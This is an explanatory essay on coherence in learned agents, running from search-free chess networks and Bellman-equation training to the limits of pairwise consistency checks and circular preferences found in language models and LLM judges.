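The network doesn't save computation in practice either. Stockfish needed about 1.5 seconds to evaluate all the moves in a typical position, whether for a training example or a real game. Even if running the network took no computation, it would have to choose about 530 million moves to save as much as Stockfish used on the training examples alone. At 40 moves per game, that is more than 13 million games. In fact, running the network takes a lot of computation, and Ruoss and colleagues say that it would do poorly in computer tournaments that limit computation.

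The network's most revealing weakness appeared in games it had practically won. In one position, a smaller version of the network could force checkmate in three moves but played a move that led to checkmate in five. Either move wins, so this was harmless in itself. But the network keeps no record of its plan from one turn to the next, so it may switch to a different winning plan, and then switch again. Ruoss and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to finish such games, and might draw or even lose them. If each extra move has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, then 50 extra moves have about a 40% chance of at least one.

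Each of these moves is correct by the standard used in training. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves needed, but Ruoss and colleagues had converted all such reports into a 100% chance of winning. Training therefore gave the network no basis for ranking a mate in three above a mate in five. A rating of 100% is also accurate only if the player goes on to carry out the win, which Stockfish would do but a network that keeps changing plans may not.

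This failure looks fixable. A network that accurately predicted the number of moves to checkmate could always choose a move that reduces that number, and would finish the game without memory or search. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish instead. When the network and Stockfish both rate all five of the network's top moves as more than 99% likely to win, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. In these positions, the consistency of the program's plan comes from computation at decision time.

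A related problem is that the network cannot detect draws by repetition, and more training would not have fixed this. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network sees only the current board, with almost no record of earlier moves. The program therefore checks for a third occurrence separately and rates any move that would cause one at 50%.

### Later chess networks

Newer networks play better without search. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's networks of similar size outperform theirs with less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows one of these networks finding the famous long king march from a game by grandmaster Nigel Short. According to Miłosz and colleagues, the Leela network they studied is already good at finishing won games, which suggests that the earlier failure was not inherent in playing without search.

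This network still fails on many longer combinations. Miłosz and colleagues tested it on positions with a forced checkmate. It solved 99.9% of those that take one move, 92.6% of those that take three and 58.0% of those that take five. If its error rate on each move stayed at the one-move level, it would solve over 99% of the five-move problems. So the failures come from misjudging moves whose benefits lie further ahead, rather than from small slips adding up.

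Part of the reason may be that Leela's network learned to imitate search, using games from a stronger player that searched. When the network plays without search, it reaches different positions from those it learned from. To correct for this, Miłosz and colleagues trained it further on games it played against itself without search. Its success on four-move checkmates rose from 77% to 81%, but the largest gain in playing strength was only about 17 Elo points.

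They also trained a copy on puzzles alone. It solved 96.8% of puzzles, the highest score in the study, compared with 93.9% for the original, but it played much worse overall. Its rating fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. This is probably because every puzzle contains a winning combination, while most positions in a real game don't.

Sandmann and colleagues found a more direct conflict inside a smaller Leela network, which outputs both a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning from a position. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the top choice partway through the network but not at the end. About two thirds of the time, the network replaced it with a quiet move. Yet in 97.0% of these puzzles, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose.

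No single ranking of moves can account for both Leela's move probabilities and its estimated winning chances in those positions. Sandmann and colleagues recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles by adjusting the network's internal activity to reduce its preference for safe play, so the network often had the information needed for a better choice. Leela's training compares the move probabilities with search results and the winning chances with game results, but never compares the two outputs with each other.

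## Bellman equations as coherence conditions that training can enforce

Enforcing coherence during training requires a condition that can be checked, and it is impossible to compare every answer with every other. For agents that plan ahead, this full comparison may be unnecessary, because the value of each state only needs to be consistent with the values of the states one step later.

The AI researcher John Wentworth introduces this idea in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* with a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. The program stores the answers it has already worked out in a table called a cache. Suppose a fault changes the 8 to 11. Anyone who sees only the entries 3, 5 and 11 can tell that something is wrong, because 3 + 5 is not 11.

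If the program had calculated later entries from the 11, they would be 16, 27 and 43. Only one relation would fail, but every later entry would be wrong. A table can also be wrong when every relation holds. In 2, 2, 4, 6, 10, each entry after the second is the sum of the two before it, but all are twice what they should be. Here, local coherence, which is agreement within each small group of answers, guarantees that the whole table is right if the first two entries are both 1.

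### From a table of answers to a table of values

Wentworth then applies the idea to a game. A player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or use a rule that halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. Moves that break these limits do nothing. Only the final number earns points, and a fixed list gives the points for each number.

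The value of a number at a given turn is the most points the player can still get from there. From 23, the four moves lead to 25, 22, 23 (which is not divisible by 5, so doubling does nothing) and 70. In a correct table, therefore,

value of 23 at turn 5 = the largest of the values of 22, 23, 25 and 70 at turn 6

A program can fill in this table backward from the last turn, computing about 1,000 entries with four lookups each. Trying every sequence of ten moves would mean checking more than a million sequences for one starting number alone. With the finished table, the player can move to whichever number has the highest value on the next turn.

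The general form of this relation is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of state s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and s′ is the state that follows. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount γ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward one step later counts 90% as much. If the next state depends on chance, the equation averages V(s′) over the possible next states. In Wentworth's game, r is always 0 and γ is 1.

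The relations in the game depend only on which moves are possible. The player's goal, the list of points, sets only the values at the end, which are a boundary condition like the two 1s that start the Fibonacci table. A new list would make the stored values out of date but leave the relations unchanged. An observer can therefore test the table without knowing the goal. If the value of 23 at turn 5 is not the largest of the four values it leads to, the table is wrong for every possible list of points.

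The test works only because all the points come at the end. If points could come at any step, setting the reward r(s, a) to V(s) − γV(s′) would make any table of values satisfy the Bellman equation.

### Testing a policy that has no table

Many policies store no values, but we can still use Wentworth's test to check whether any coherent values could account for their choices. His example is a system that swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. Coherent values can account for these swaps only if all three foods are worth the same and the system may choose arbitrarily between equally good options. Otherwise, like the professor with three contracts, it would need values that rank each option above another in a circle.

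In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, the policy of always staying put is one case of a more general result, again for a world without chance where only the final state matters. A policy that chooses A over B in one situation and B over A in another can be optimal only if A and B have the same value, so the final states it reaches from them must also have the same value. If equalities of this kind link all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that values them all equally. Otherwise, we can rank the unlinked groups of final states by the policy's choices between them, which gives a goal that the policy pursues optimally.

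Wentworth notes that the discussion of caches covers neither chance nor approximation, but expects a policy that is far from coherent to be far from optimal too. The toy theorem extends fairly easily to approximate optimality, where the two sides of each equality differ by a small amount. Extending it to chance is harder because, although random moves are only a minor complication, the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in.

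A reader of the cache post raised a problem with applying the test to language models. A reversal can show up only if the agent can reach the same options by different routes. A language model's state is all the text so far, and each step adds a token (a word or part of a word), so only one route leads to any given state. Every policy therefore passes the test, including every language model. A useful test would have to treat some different texts as the same situation, such as two wordings of one question.

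### Training on the equation

A reinforcement learning program usually can't fill in its table backward, because it doesn't know the rules or there are too many states. Instead, it can use the Bellman equation to correct its estimates as it goes. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this for the values of a fixed policy. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

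Each update moves the current estimate V(s) toward the target r + γV(s′), and the step size α sets how much of the difference between them to correct. The target is itself partly an estimate because it includes V(s′). Researchers call this use of one estimate to correct another "bootstrapping".

Suppose an agent always moves from A to B to C and then finishes with a reward of 10. If γ is 0.9, the correct values are 10 for C, 9 for B and 8.1 for A. The estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5.

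| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After run 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Correct value | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

In the first run, only the last step brings a reward, so the estimate for C moves halfway from 0 to 10 and the others stay at 0. In the second run, the target for B is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and B moves halfway there, to 2.25. In the third, the target for A is 0.9 × 2.25, or about 2.03, and A moves to 1.01. Each run extends the reward's effect back by one state, and with enough runs all three estimates approach the correct values.

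Q-learning stores a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state, and its target assumes the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose the agent can also stop at B for a reward of 6 and has already learned this, while its estimate for continuing from B is still 4.5. The next time it moves from A to B, the target is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the estimate for that move rises from 1.01 to 3.21, even if the agent then continues to C. Later, when the estimate for continuing from B has risen close to 9, the target for A will be close to 8.1. Because the target doesn't depend on what the agent does next, Q-learning can learn the best policy from records of a different one, which is called off-policy learning.

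### What a small Bellman error guarantees

These updates converge for a table because of the discount. Suppose the largest value error, the difference between an estimate and the correct value, is 10, and we replace every estimate with the right side of the Bellman equation. The rewards on that side are exact, so all the error comes from V(s′), which is multiplied by γ. Taking the maximum over actions can't increase the largest error. After one round, the largest error is at most 10γ, and after two rounds it is at most 10γ². Mathematicians call an operation that shrinks distances this way a contraction. At γ = 0.9, ten rounds reduce the error to 35% of its original size or less, but at γ = 0.99 it can take 69 rounds to halve it.

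The same reasoning shows how wrong a table can be if it nearly satisfies the equation. The Bellman error of an estimate is the difference between the two sides. Let e be the largest Bellman error in the table and Δ the largest value error. Each estimate is within e of the right side, which is within γΔ of the correct value, so

Δ ≤ e + γΔ, and therefore Δ ≤ e/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, a Bellman error of 0.1 allows a value error as large as 10. For example, if every value estimate is too high by 10, the right side of the Bellman equation is too high by 9.9, so the two sides differ by only 0.1.

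*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows how misleading the Bellman error can be as a measure of accuracy. If all value estimates are too high by 1, the Bellman error at γ = 0.99 is 0.01. If each estimate is randomly too high or too low by 1, the average absolute Bellman error is about 1. The estimates are equally inaccurate in both cases, but in the first case the errors in successive states' estimates nearly cancel.

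If all values are too high by the same amount, though, the options keep their order and the agent chooses as well as before. Only uneven errors can change its choices. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, give the usual bound on the resulting loss as 2e/(1 − γ), or 20 in the example above, and consider it too loose to be of much practical use.

### Errors that the data cannot reveal

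The guarantee also requires a small Bellman error in every state, but training can measure that error only on the steps in its data. Suppose state A leads to state B, there are no rewards anywhere, and the data include the step from A to B but no steps from B. With γ = 0.99, estimates of 99 for A and 100 for B satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on all the data, though both correct values are 0.

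Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice with five simulated robots, estimating the values of an expert policy using data from noisier versions of it. They compared two training methods. Bellman residual minimization adjusts both sides of the equation to bring them together. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the right side fixed as a target, fits the left side to it, and then recalculates the target.

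With the noisiest data for the humanoid robot, Bellman residual minimization reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its estimates were off by 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared Bellman error of 484, but its estimates were off by 10%. It was more accurate on every dataset from a noisy policy. With data from the expert policy, both methods were fairly accurate.

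Fitted Q-evaluation is the better remedy because it can't reduce the error by changing the target to suit the estimate. But it still depends on the network generalizing well to states missing from the data. For the simulated cheetah, the method's error grew from 3% with the expert's data to 25% with the noisiest data.

### Updates that diverge

Holding the target fixed creates a different risk when estimates for different states share weights, because correcting one estimate also changes others, including the next target. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states and a discount of 0.99. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so both correct values are 0.

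Training can move the estimates away from the correct values. Suppose the network has a single weight w and estimates the values as w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. The correct w is 0, but suppose it starts at 1. The target for both states is then 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. State 1's estimate is 1, so its update raises w, while state 2's estimate is 2, so its update lowers w slightly. At a step size of 0.1, these updates multiply w by 1.098 and 0.996. If the data contain both steps equally often, 100 rounds make w more than 7,000 times larger. An agent acting in this world would spend nearly all its time in state 2, and with data in those proportions w would shrink to 0.

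Researchers call this combination of approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Q-learning with neural networks has all three and succeeded because two techniques made it stable enough in practice. One, experience replay, trains the network on stored past steps. The other, a target network, is a copy of the network that supplies the targets and changes only occasionally. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the target network slows the movement of the targets but doesn't stop it. In the two-state example, even if w fits the frozen targets as closely as possible, it still grows by about 19% each time the copy changes.

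Bellman residual minimization would solve the example, since the two sides agree in both states only if w is 0, but this method did badly when data were missing. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a newer option, which combines a target network with limits on the size of the estimates. This makes Q-learning provably stable for linear approximators, though some error remains from the approximation itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) traces the loss of the contraction mainly to a mismatch between the policy that collects the data and the greedy policy in the targets, which always picks the action with the highest estimate. Broadly, the problem goes away if the data adequately cover the situations the greedy policy would encounter.

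### Choices that no single policy can combine

Q-learning picks the best next action separately for each target, without checking whether one policy could make all these choices. Lu and colleagues call the resulting error delusional bias. In their example, an agent starts in the first of four states and can continue or stop in each one. Continuing from the fourth state gives a reward of 2 and ends the game. Stopping in the first gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10% chance of sending the agent to the fourth state instead of ending the game. All other rewards are zero. Without discounting, the best policy is to continue in every state, for a total reward of 2.

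However, the agent's value estimates depend on only two weights, w and u:

| Estimate | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.8w | 0.8w | −w | −w |
| Stop | u | 0 | 0 | u |

The agent needs a positive w to continue from state 2 and a negative w to continue from state 3, so it can't do both. The best available policy is to stop in state 1 and continue if it lands in state 4, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average. The weights w = −2 and u = 0.5 produce this policy.

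Q-learning doesn't settle on these weights. At w = −2, continuing from state 3 has an estimated value of 2, so the target for continuing from state 2 is also 2. The estimate for continuing from state 2 is −1.6, so the update raises w. But raising w lowers the estimates for continuing from states 3 and 4, which lowers the target that led to the update. When the agent takes random actions half the time during training, the weights end up near w = −0.235 and u = 0.279. The agent then stops in state 4 as well as state 1, and earns only 0.3.

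This is a counterexample to premise 2, that training selects a coherent policy the network can represent. Lu and colleagues argue that bigger networks, more data and more computation don't solve the problem, because any network of fixed size has some combinations of choices it can't produce. Such conflicts might still be less common in bigger networks.

Their remedy stores alternative values for each action, along with the choices that each value depends on, and discards combinations of choices that no weights can produce. They tested it on a four-by-four grid with linear estimates based on random features. Ordinary methods produced worthless policies in nine of ten trials, while the new method came close to the best possible result. However, the new method must repeatedly check whether any weights could produce a given set of choices, which is easy for linear estimates but can be intractable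 for neural networks.

*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) replaces this check with a penalty. Whenever a target is computed assuming a certain action in the next state, the loss penalizes the network for rating any other action there more highly. At one fixed strength, the penalty improved on ordinary deep Q-learning in 11 of 19 Atari games. Su and colleagues then added a search over several networks, each trained with different assumed actions. Compared with training the same number of networks without the penalty, this improved scores by at least 10% in 16 of 59 games and by 1% to 10% in another 19, while scores fell by more than 1% in 8. So delusional bias probably occurs in practice, but removing it usually has a modest effect.

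*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) describes a related failure that can occur without bootstrapping. An agent that alternates between estimating values and choosing actions greedily can keep switching between policies, even if it can represent the best one.

### Consistency along whole paths

The methods above train values and derive a policy from them. Leela's chess network outputs both, and its training never compares the two. Path consistency learning, which Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, makes this comparison directly. It gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied, with a strength τ, so the best policy gives every action some probability. In a world without chance, the best policy π and its values then satisfy

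V(s) = r(s, a) + γ V(s′) − τ log π(a | s), for every action a

Suppose τ is 1 and two actions end the game with rewards of 2 and 1. The best policy chooses them with probabilities of about 0.731 and 0.269, and the value of the state is about 2.31. The equation holds for both actions, since 2 − log 0.731 and 1 − log 0.269 are both about 2.31. An ordinary Bellman equation for state values requires equality only for the best action.

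Because the condition covers every action, training can use any recorded sequence of actions, good or bad. Adding up the discounted equations along a path cancels the intermediate values and leaves a condition that relates the values of the first and last states to the rewards and the policy's probabilities. Training penalizes the square of any violation. Nachum and colleagues prove that if the condition holds for every state and action, both the policy and the values are optimal. In their experiments, the method clearly outperformed strong alternatives on several benchmarks.

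Squared violations are less reliable when outcomes are random. A value of 5 is correct before a coin flip that pays 0 or 10, but the payoff always differs from that value by 5. This problem doesn't arise when a language model writes text, because the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, take advantage of this by treating a model's whole answer as one path. If x is the question and y the answer, the condition is

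log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = r(y)/β − V(x)

Here π_ref is a reference model that the trained model should stay close to, r(y) is the reward for the answer, and β controls how close it should stay. V(x) is the same for all answers to a question, so training should multiply the probabilities of all correct answers by one factor and those of all wrong answers by a smaller one. Yuan and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best policy even with data from other policies, provided the model can represent the correct values. On six mathematics benchmarks, it scored an average of 1.3 percentage points higher than GRPO, a widely used training method.

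*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Lianfa Li, 2026) also compares answers to the same question. The method takes each answer's violation of the condition and subtracts the average violation of the other answers. This cancels V(x), so the model could satisfy this part of the training with the wrong V(x). Li therefore keeps a small penalty on the original violations. In Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 74% to 84%, while the share solved on the first attempt barely changed, from 55% to 56%.

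The equation can also repair values that training has ignored. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's responses, and standard training uses only its score for the finished response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) trains the score at each token to predict both the next score and the final one, much as TD learning does. When the largest network, with 32 billion weights, was given only the first half of each of two responses, its accuracy at picking the better one rose from 60.1% to 88.9%. Accuracy on finished responses stayed about the same.

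One of Nikulkov's tests happens to resemble Wentworth's cache. When a response listing the Fibonacci numbers contained 10 instead of 8, the score fell sharply at the error and partly recovered as later numbers were correct. The standard reward model's scores were too noisy to show this. Further tests found that the intermediate scores only approximate the averages they should equal. The new training also fits these scores to the model's own final score, so if the final score is wrong, the training makes the earlier ones agree with it.

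## Why agreement between pairs does not make the whole coherent

If a table of discounted values satisfies the Bellman equation exactly in every state, all its values are correct. Local conditions often give no such guarantee for probabilities and preferences, because every pair of answers may agree while the whole set contradicts itself.

### Three events that cannot all differ

Suppose a forecaster gives each of three events, A, B and C, a probability of 1/2 and is certain that exactly one event in each pair will happen. The beliefs about any one pair are coherent, since a fair coin could decide which of the two events happens. But if exactly one of A and B happens, C must have the same outcome as one of them, which contradicts the forecaster's belief about that pair. So no joint distribution (a single assignment of probabilities to all eight combinations of outcomes) fits all the forecaster's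 beliefs.

A bettor can sell this forecaster one $1 ticket for each of the three pairs, which pays $1 if the two events in that pair differ. At most two pairs can differ, so the bettor takes in $3, pays out at most $2 and keeps at least a third of each dollar staked. A bettor who can trade only on A, B and whether they differ cannot guarantee a profit.

Wainwright, Jaakkola and Willsky use this case in *MAP estimation via agreement on trees* as their simplest example of local agreement without a joint distribution. *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (2010) discusses an older version in which suitors must pick, from three boxes, two that are both full or both empty. Two of the three boxes must match, yet every suitor fails. Nobody sees a contradiction because a suitor can open only two boxes.

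The problem also arises with less artificial numbers. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives an example in which a doctor believes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, and studies find each gene in 60% of patients. The figures for any two of the genes are compatible with the doctor's belief, since 40% of patients could have only the first, 40% only the second and 20% both. But the belief implies an average of at least 2 genes per patient, and three genes at 60% give an average of only 1.8.

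### Preferences that run in a circle

An agent's preferences are consistent on a pair if it doesn't prefer each option to the other. The professor with three contracts has consistent preferences on every pair and still loses $60.

If an agent has a strict preference between every two options, checking all groups of three is enough to rule out cycles of any length. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. It must also have a preference between A and C. If it prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it prefers A to C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle until only three options remain.

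A thousand options contain about 166 million groups of three, but a program doesn't have to go through them all. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, cite a formula by Kendall and Smith for the number of circles of three among n options:

number of circles = n(n² − 1)/24 − (1/8) Σᵢ dᵢ²

Here dᵢ is the number of comparisons that option i wins minus the number it loses. Each of the professor's contracts wins one comparison and loses one, so every dᵢ is 0 and the formula gives 3 × 8/24 = 1 circle.

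The shortcut of checking only triples fails when comparisons are missing. If nobody has asked the agent to compare A with C or B with D, the circle of four remains, but no group of three has all its comparisons, so checking triples can't detect the problem.

Jiang and colleagues make the same point about preferences with numerical strengths, which they compare to exchange rates. If every pair of currencies trades directly and no route through three currencies makes a profit, then a single list of prices accounts for all the rates. If some pairs don't trade, a longer route may still make a profit. Their method uses least squares to split a set of comparisons into three parts: one that a single score for each option can explain, one due to inconsistent triangles, and one due to longer loops. They suggest that when most of the inconsistency is in the triangles, the order of closely ranked options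 is unreliable but the broad ranking can still be trusted.

### The shape of coherent probabilities

Geometry explains in general terms what pairwise checks miss. The forecaster's six probabilities (for A, B, C and the three pairs differing) are the coordinates of a point in six-dimensional space. Each of the eight possible outcomes is also a point, with every coordinate either 0 or 1. If only A happens, the coordinates are 1 for A, 0 for B and C, 1 for the two pairs that include A, and 0 for the pair B and C. A list of probabilities is coherent if it is a weighted average of these eight points, where the weights are the probabilities of the outcomes. All such averages form a solid with flat faces, called the marginal polytope.

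A local relaxation is a simpler solid that contains the marginal polytope. It keeps only the conditions that apply within small groups. For pairs, the four joint probabilities of each pair must be nonnegative and add up to 1, and every pair that includes a given event must imply the same probability for it. The forecaster's list meets all these conditions but lies outside the marginal polytope. It violates the condition that the probabilities of differing add up to at most 2 across all three pairs.

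This can mislead a planning agent. In the example by Wainwright and colleagues, a plan in effect earns one point for each pair that differs. An agent that searches for the best plan using only the pairwise conditions will expect 3 points, but no plan can earn more than 2.

Adding conditions on larger groups of events makes the relaxation tighter. *Convergence Rates of Smooth Message Passing with Rounding in Entropy-Regularized MAP Inference* (2019) describes the Sherali–Adams hierarchy, which requires consistent joint distributions for groups of two, then three, and so on. Each step produces a polytope that fits inside the previous one, and the last, which covers all n events, is the marginal polytope itself. The number of pairwise conditions grows with the square of n, but the number needed for the full marginal polytope grows faster than any fixed power of n.

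### Bettors who can use only a few claims

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) connects these relaxations to Dutch books through the ladder theorem. A bettor who may combine bets on at most k logically related claims can guarantee a profit exactly when some such group of claims is incoherent by itself. The proof applies de Finetti's theorem to each group separately, since the payout of bets on a group depends only on the claims in that group. The most this bettor can guarantee per unit staked is the largest arbitrage profit in any one group. Raising k can increase this amount but never reduce it, and when k covers all the claims, this amount equals the arbitrage profit for the whole set.

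In the three-event example, the claims might be that A and B differ, that B and C differ, and that A and C differ. A bettor can guarantee a profit only by using all three claims, and that profit is 1/3 per unit staked.

Checking claims in groups of up to k will miss some contradictions, however large k is. For example, a forecaster might be certain that each of 20 events in a ring matches the next, except that the last differs from the first. Any 19 of these claims can be true together, so a bettor limited to 19 cannot guarantee a profit. A bettor who sells tickets on all 20 is guaranteed a profit, but only 1/20 per unit staked. In longer rings of this kind, the contradiction is harder to find but also less profitable per unit staked.

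For a fixed k, checking every group of k claims takes polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of claims. A hundred claims contain 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five, and each group needs only a small calculation.

Checking all the claims together is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a program can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time if given suitable evidence. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, since a polynomial-time method for any of them would yield one for every problem in the class. Finger explains why checking coherence is NP-complete. It is in NP because any k coherent probabilities fit some distribution in which at most k + 1 outcomes have positive probability, and a short list of those outcomes serves as the evidence. It is as hard as any problem in NP because, when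 every stated probability is 1, it becomes the standard logic problem of deciding whether all the statements can be true together.

*A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation* (Potyka, 2018) shows that checking coherence takes polynomial time when the conditions concern only the probabilities of single events, such as a requirement that A be at least as likely as B. Without such conditions, any numbers between 0 and 1 are coherent for logically unrelated events, because the events could be independent. But checking coherence becomes intractable once claims may join just two events with "and" or "or".

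An NP-complete problem does not necessarily require exponential time. Whether such problems can be solved in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog *Computational Complexity*. Researchers often relied on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that an NP-complete logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of variables.

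The new algorithms are still far from polynomial. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that they do not speed up every problem in NP, because translating a problem into 3-SAT may introduce too many variables. Finger describes a translation for coherence that increases the number of variables cubically, so the new algorithms would not help with that translation.

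Producing coherent probabilities can be much easier than checking probabilities that someone has already stated. A forecaster who treats every event as an independent coin flip will answer every question about pairs coherently without checking anything, but those answers ignore any evidence that the events are connected. A useful policy has to learn these connections, and if it learns them separately, they may not be consistent with each other.

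### How small tolerances add up

Training usually leaves small errors, so a realistic check has to allow some tolerance. In a valid argument, the probability that the conclusion is false cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that the premises are false. Dragonevskiy considers forecasts that may violate this rule by up to d at each step. Let q(0) be the probability of an initial claim and q(n) the probability of the conclusion after n steps. Each step uses the previous conclusion and at most m further premises, each with a probability of at least 1 − e. Then

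1 − q(n) ≤ 1 − q(0) + n(me + d)

Suppose that q(0) = 0.99, that each step adds one premise, and that e and d are both 0.01. After 20 steps, the right side is 0.01 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.41. The bound therefore guarantees only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.59, although every premise has a probability of at least 0.99 and every step is within 0.01 of coherence. After 50 steps, the right side is 1.01, so the bound allows the conclusion to have any probability.

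About half of this loss would remain even with perfect coherence. If d is 0, the guarantee after 20 steps is 0.79, because any of the 21 premises might be false. The tolerance accounts for the other 0.20 of the loss. Both figures are worst cases. If the 21 premises were independent and each had a probability of exactly 0.99, the probability that all are true would be about 0.81. The discount in a Bellman equation keeps the accumulated error below a fixed limit, but this bound has no discount, so the possible loss grows with every step.

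Dragonevskiy also says that overconfidence in the conclusion gives a bettor a guaranteed profit. The inequality alone does not support this, since it only sets a minimum for the probability that a coherent forecaster can give the conclusion. A conclusion can be much more likely than the premises it was derived from, as when a person infers that a coin will land heads or tails from a shaky prediction that it will land heads. A bettor can instead exploit a probability below the minimum.

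### When local agreement is enough

Pairwise agreement does guarantee coherence if the pairs form no loops. Draw a dot for each event and a line between two events whenever the forecaster states their joint probabilities. The three-event example forms a triangle. If the forecaster withdraws the claim about A and C, two lines remain, and the following formula combines the two pairs into one joint distribution:

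P(a, b, c) = P(a, b) × P(b, c) / P(b)

In this distribution, A and B always differ and B and C always differ, so A and C always match. The withdrawn claim was the only one that prevented a coherent joint distribution.

Wainwright and colleagues show that the pairwise conditions are exact for any tree, which is a connected graph without loops. Vorob'ev's 1962 theorem extends this to larger groups of events. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) describes the idea as gluing distributions together where they overlap. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) states the theorem in both directions. Distributions that agree in pairs always fit one joint distribution if the groups form no loops, in a suitably extended sense. If the groups do form loops, some distributions agree in pairs but fit no joint distribution.

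Coherence can be much easier to check when dependence is tree-shaped. Suppose a forecaster states joint probabilities of rain for each pair of neighboring days in a 30-day month. The forecaster has to reconcile only 29 tables and doesn't need to consider whole sequences of wet and dry days. But if a user also asks for the probability that the first and last days are both wet, answering that question separately closes a loop, and the answer may contradict the rest.

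For preferences, a single score for each option is enough. An agent that always prefers the option with the higher score cannot have a circle of any length, for the same reason that no utility function fits the professor's preferences. Many reward models work this way. They use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability of preferring response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

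P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that a model that gives each option a single score cannot represent cyclic preferences, even if the people it learns from have them. Suppose three people rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Single scores can't reproduce these majorities, so training will produce a coherent model that misdescribes the group.

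### Circles and contradictions in language models

A language model can compare two options without giving either a score. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models for circular preferences on four tasks. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person to sacrifice in a driving accident, the larger of two cities or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

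Some circular preferences could be random slips around a single ranking. In that case, if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this condition than random slips could explain, and the violations remained when they held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Violations also appeared in comparisons of city populations, which have a correct ranking.

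They propose that a model behaves as if it contained several rankings and drew one of them for each answer, like the three people whose majorities form a circle. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-back choices better than a single ranking. The method inferred nearly five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the accident dilemmas, but only one for Gemma 4 31B. This explanation seems incomplete, because violations appeared in all 28 combinations of model and task, but the method found essentially one ranking in eight of them.

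Language models that judge other models can also make circular judgments, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such circles both when the three competing models had similar overall win rates and when those rates were far apart. Chawla and colleagues note that these circles can make a ranking depend on which model serves as the baseline.

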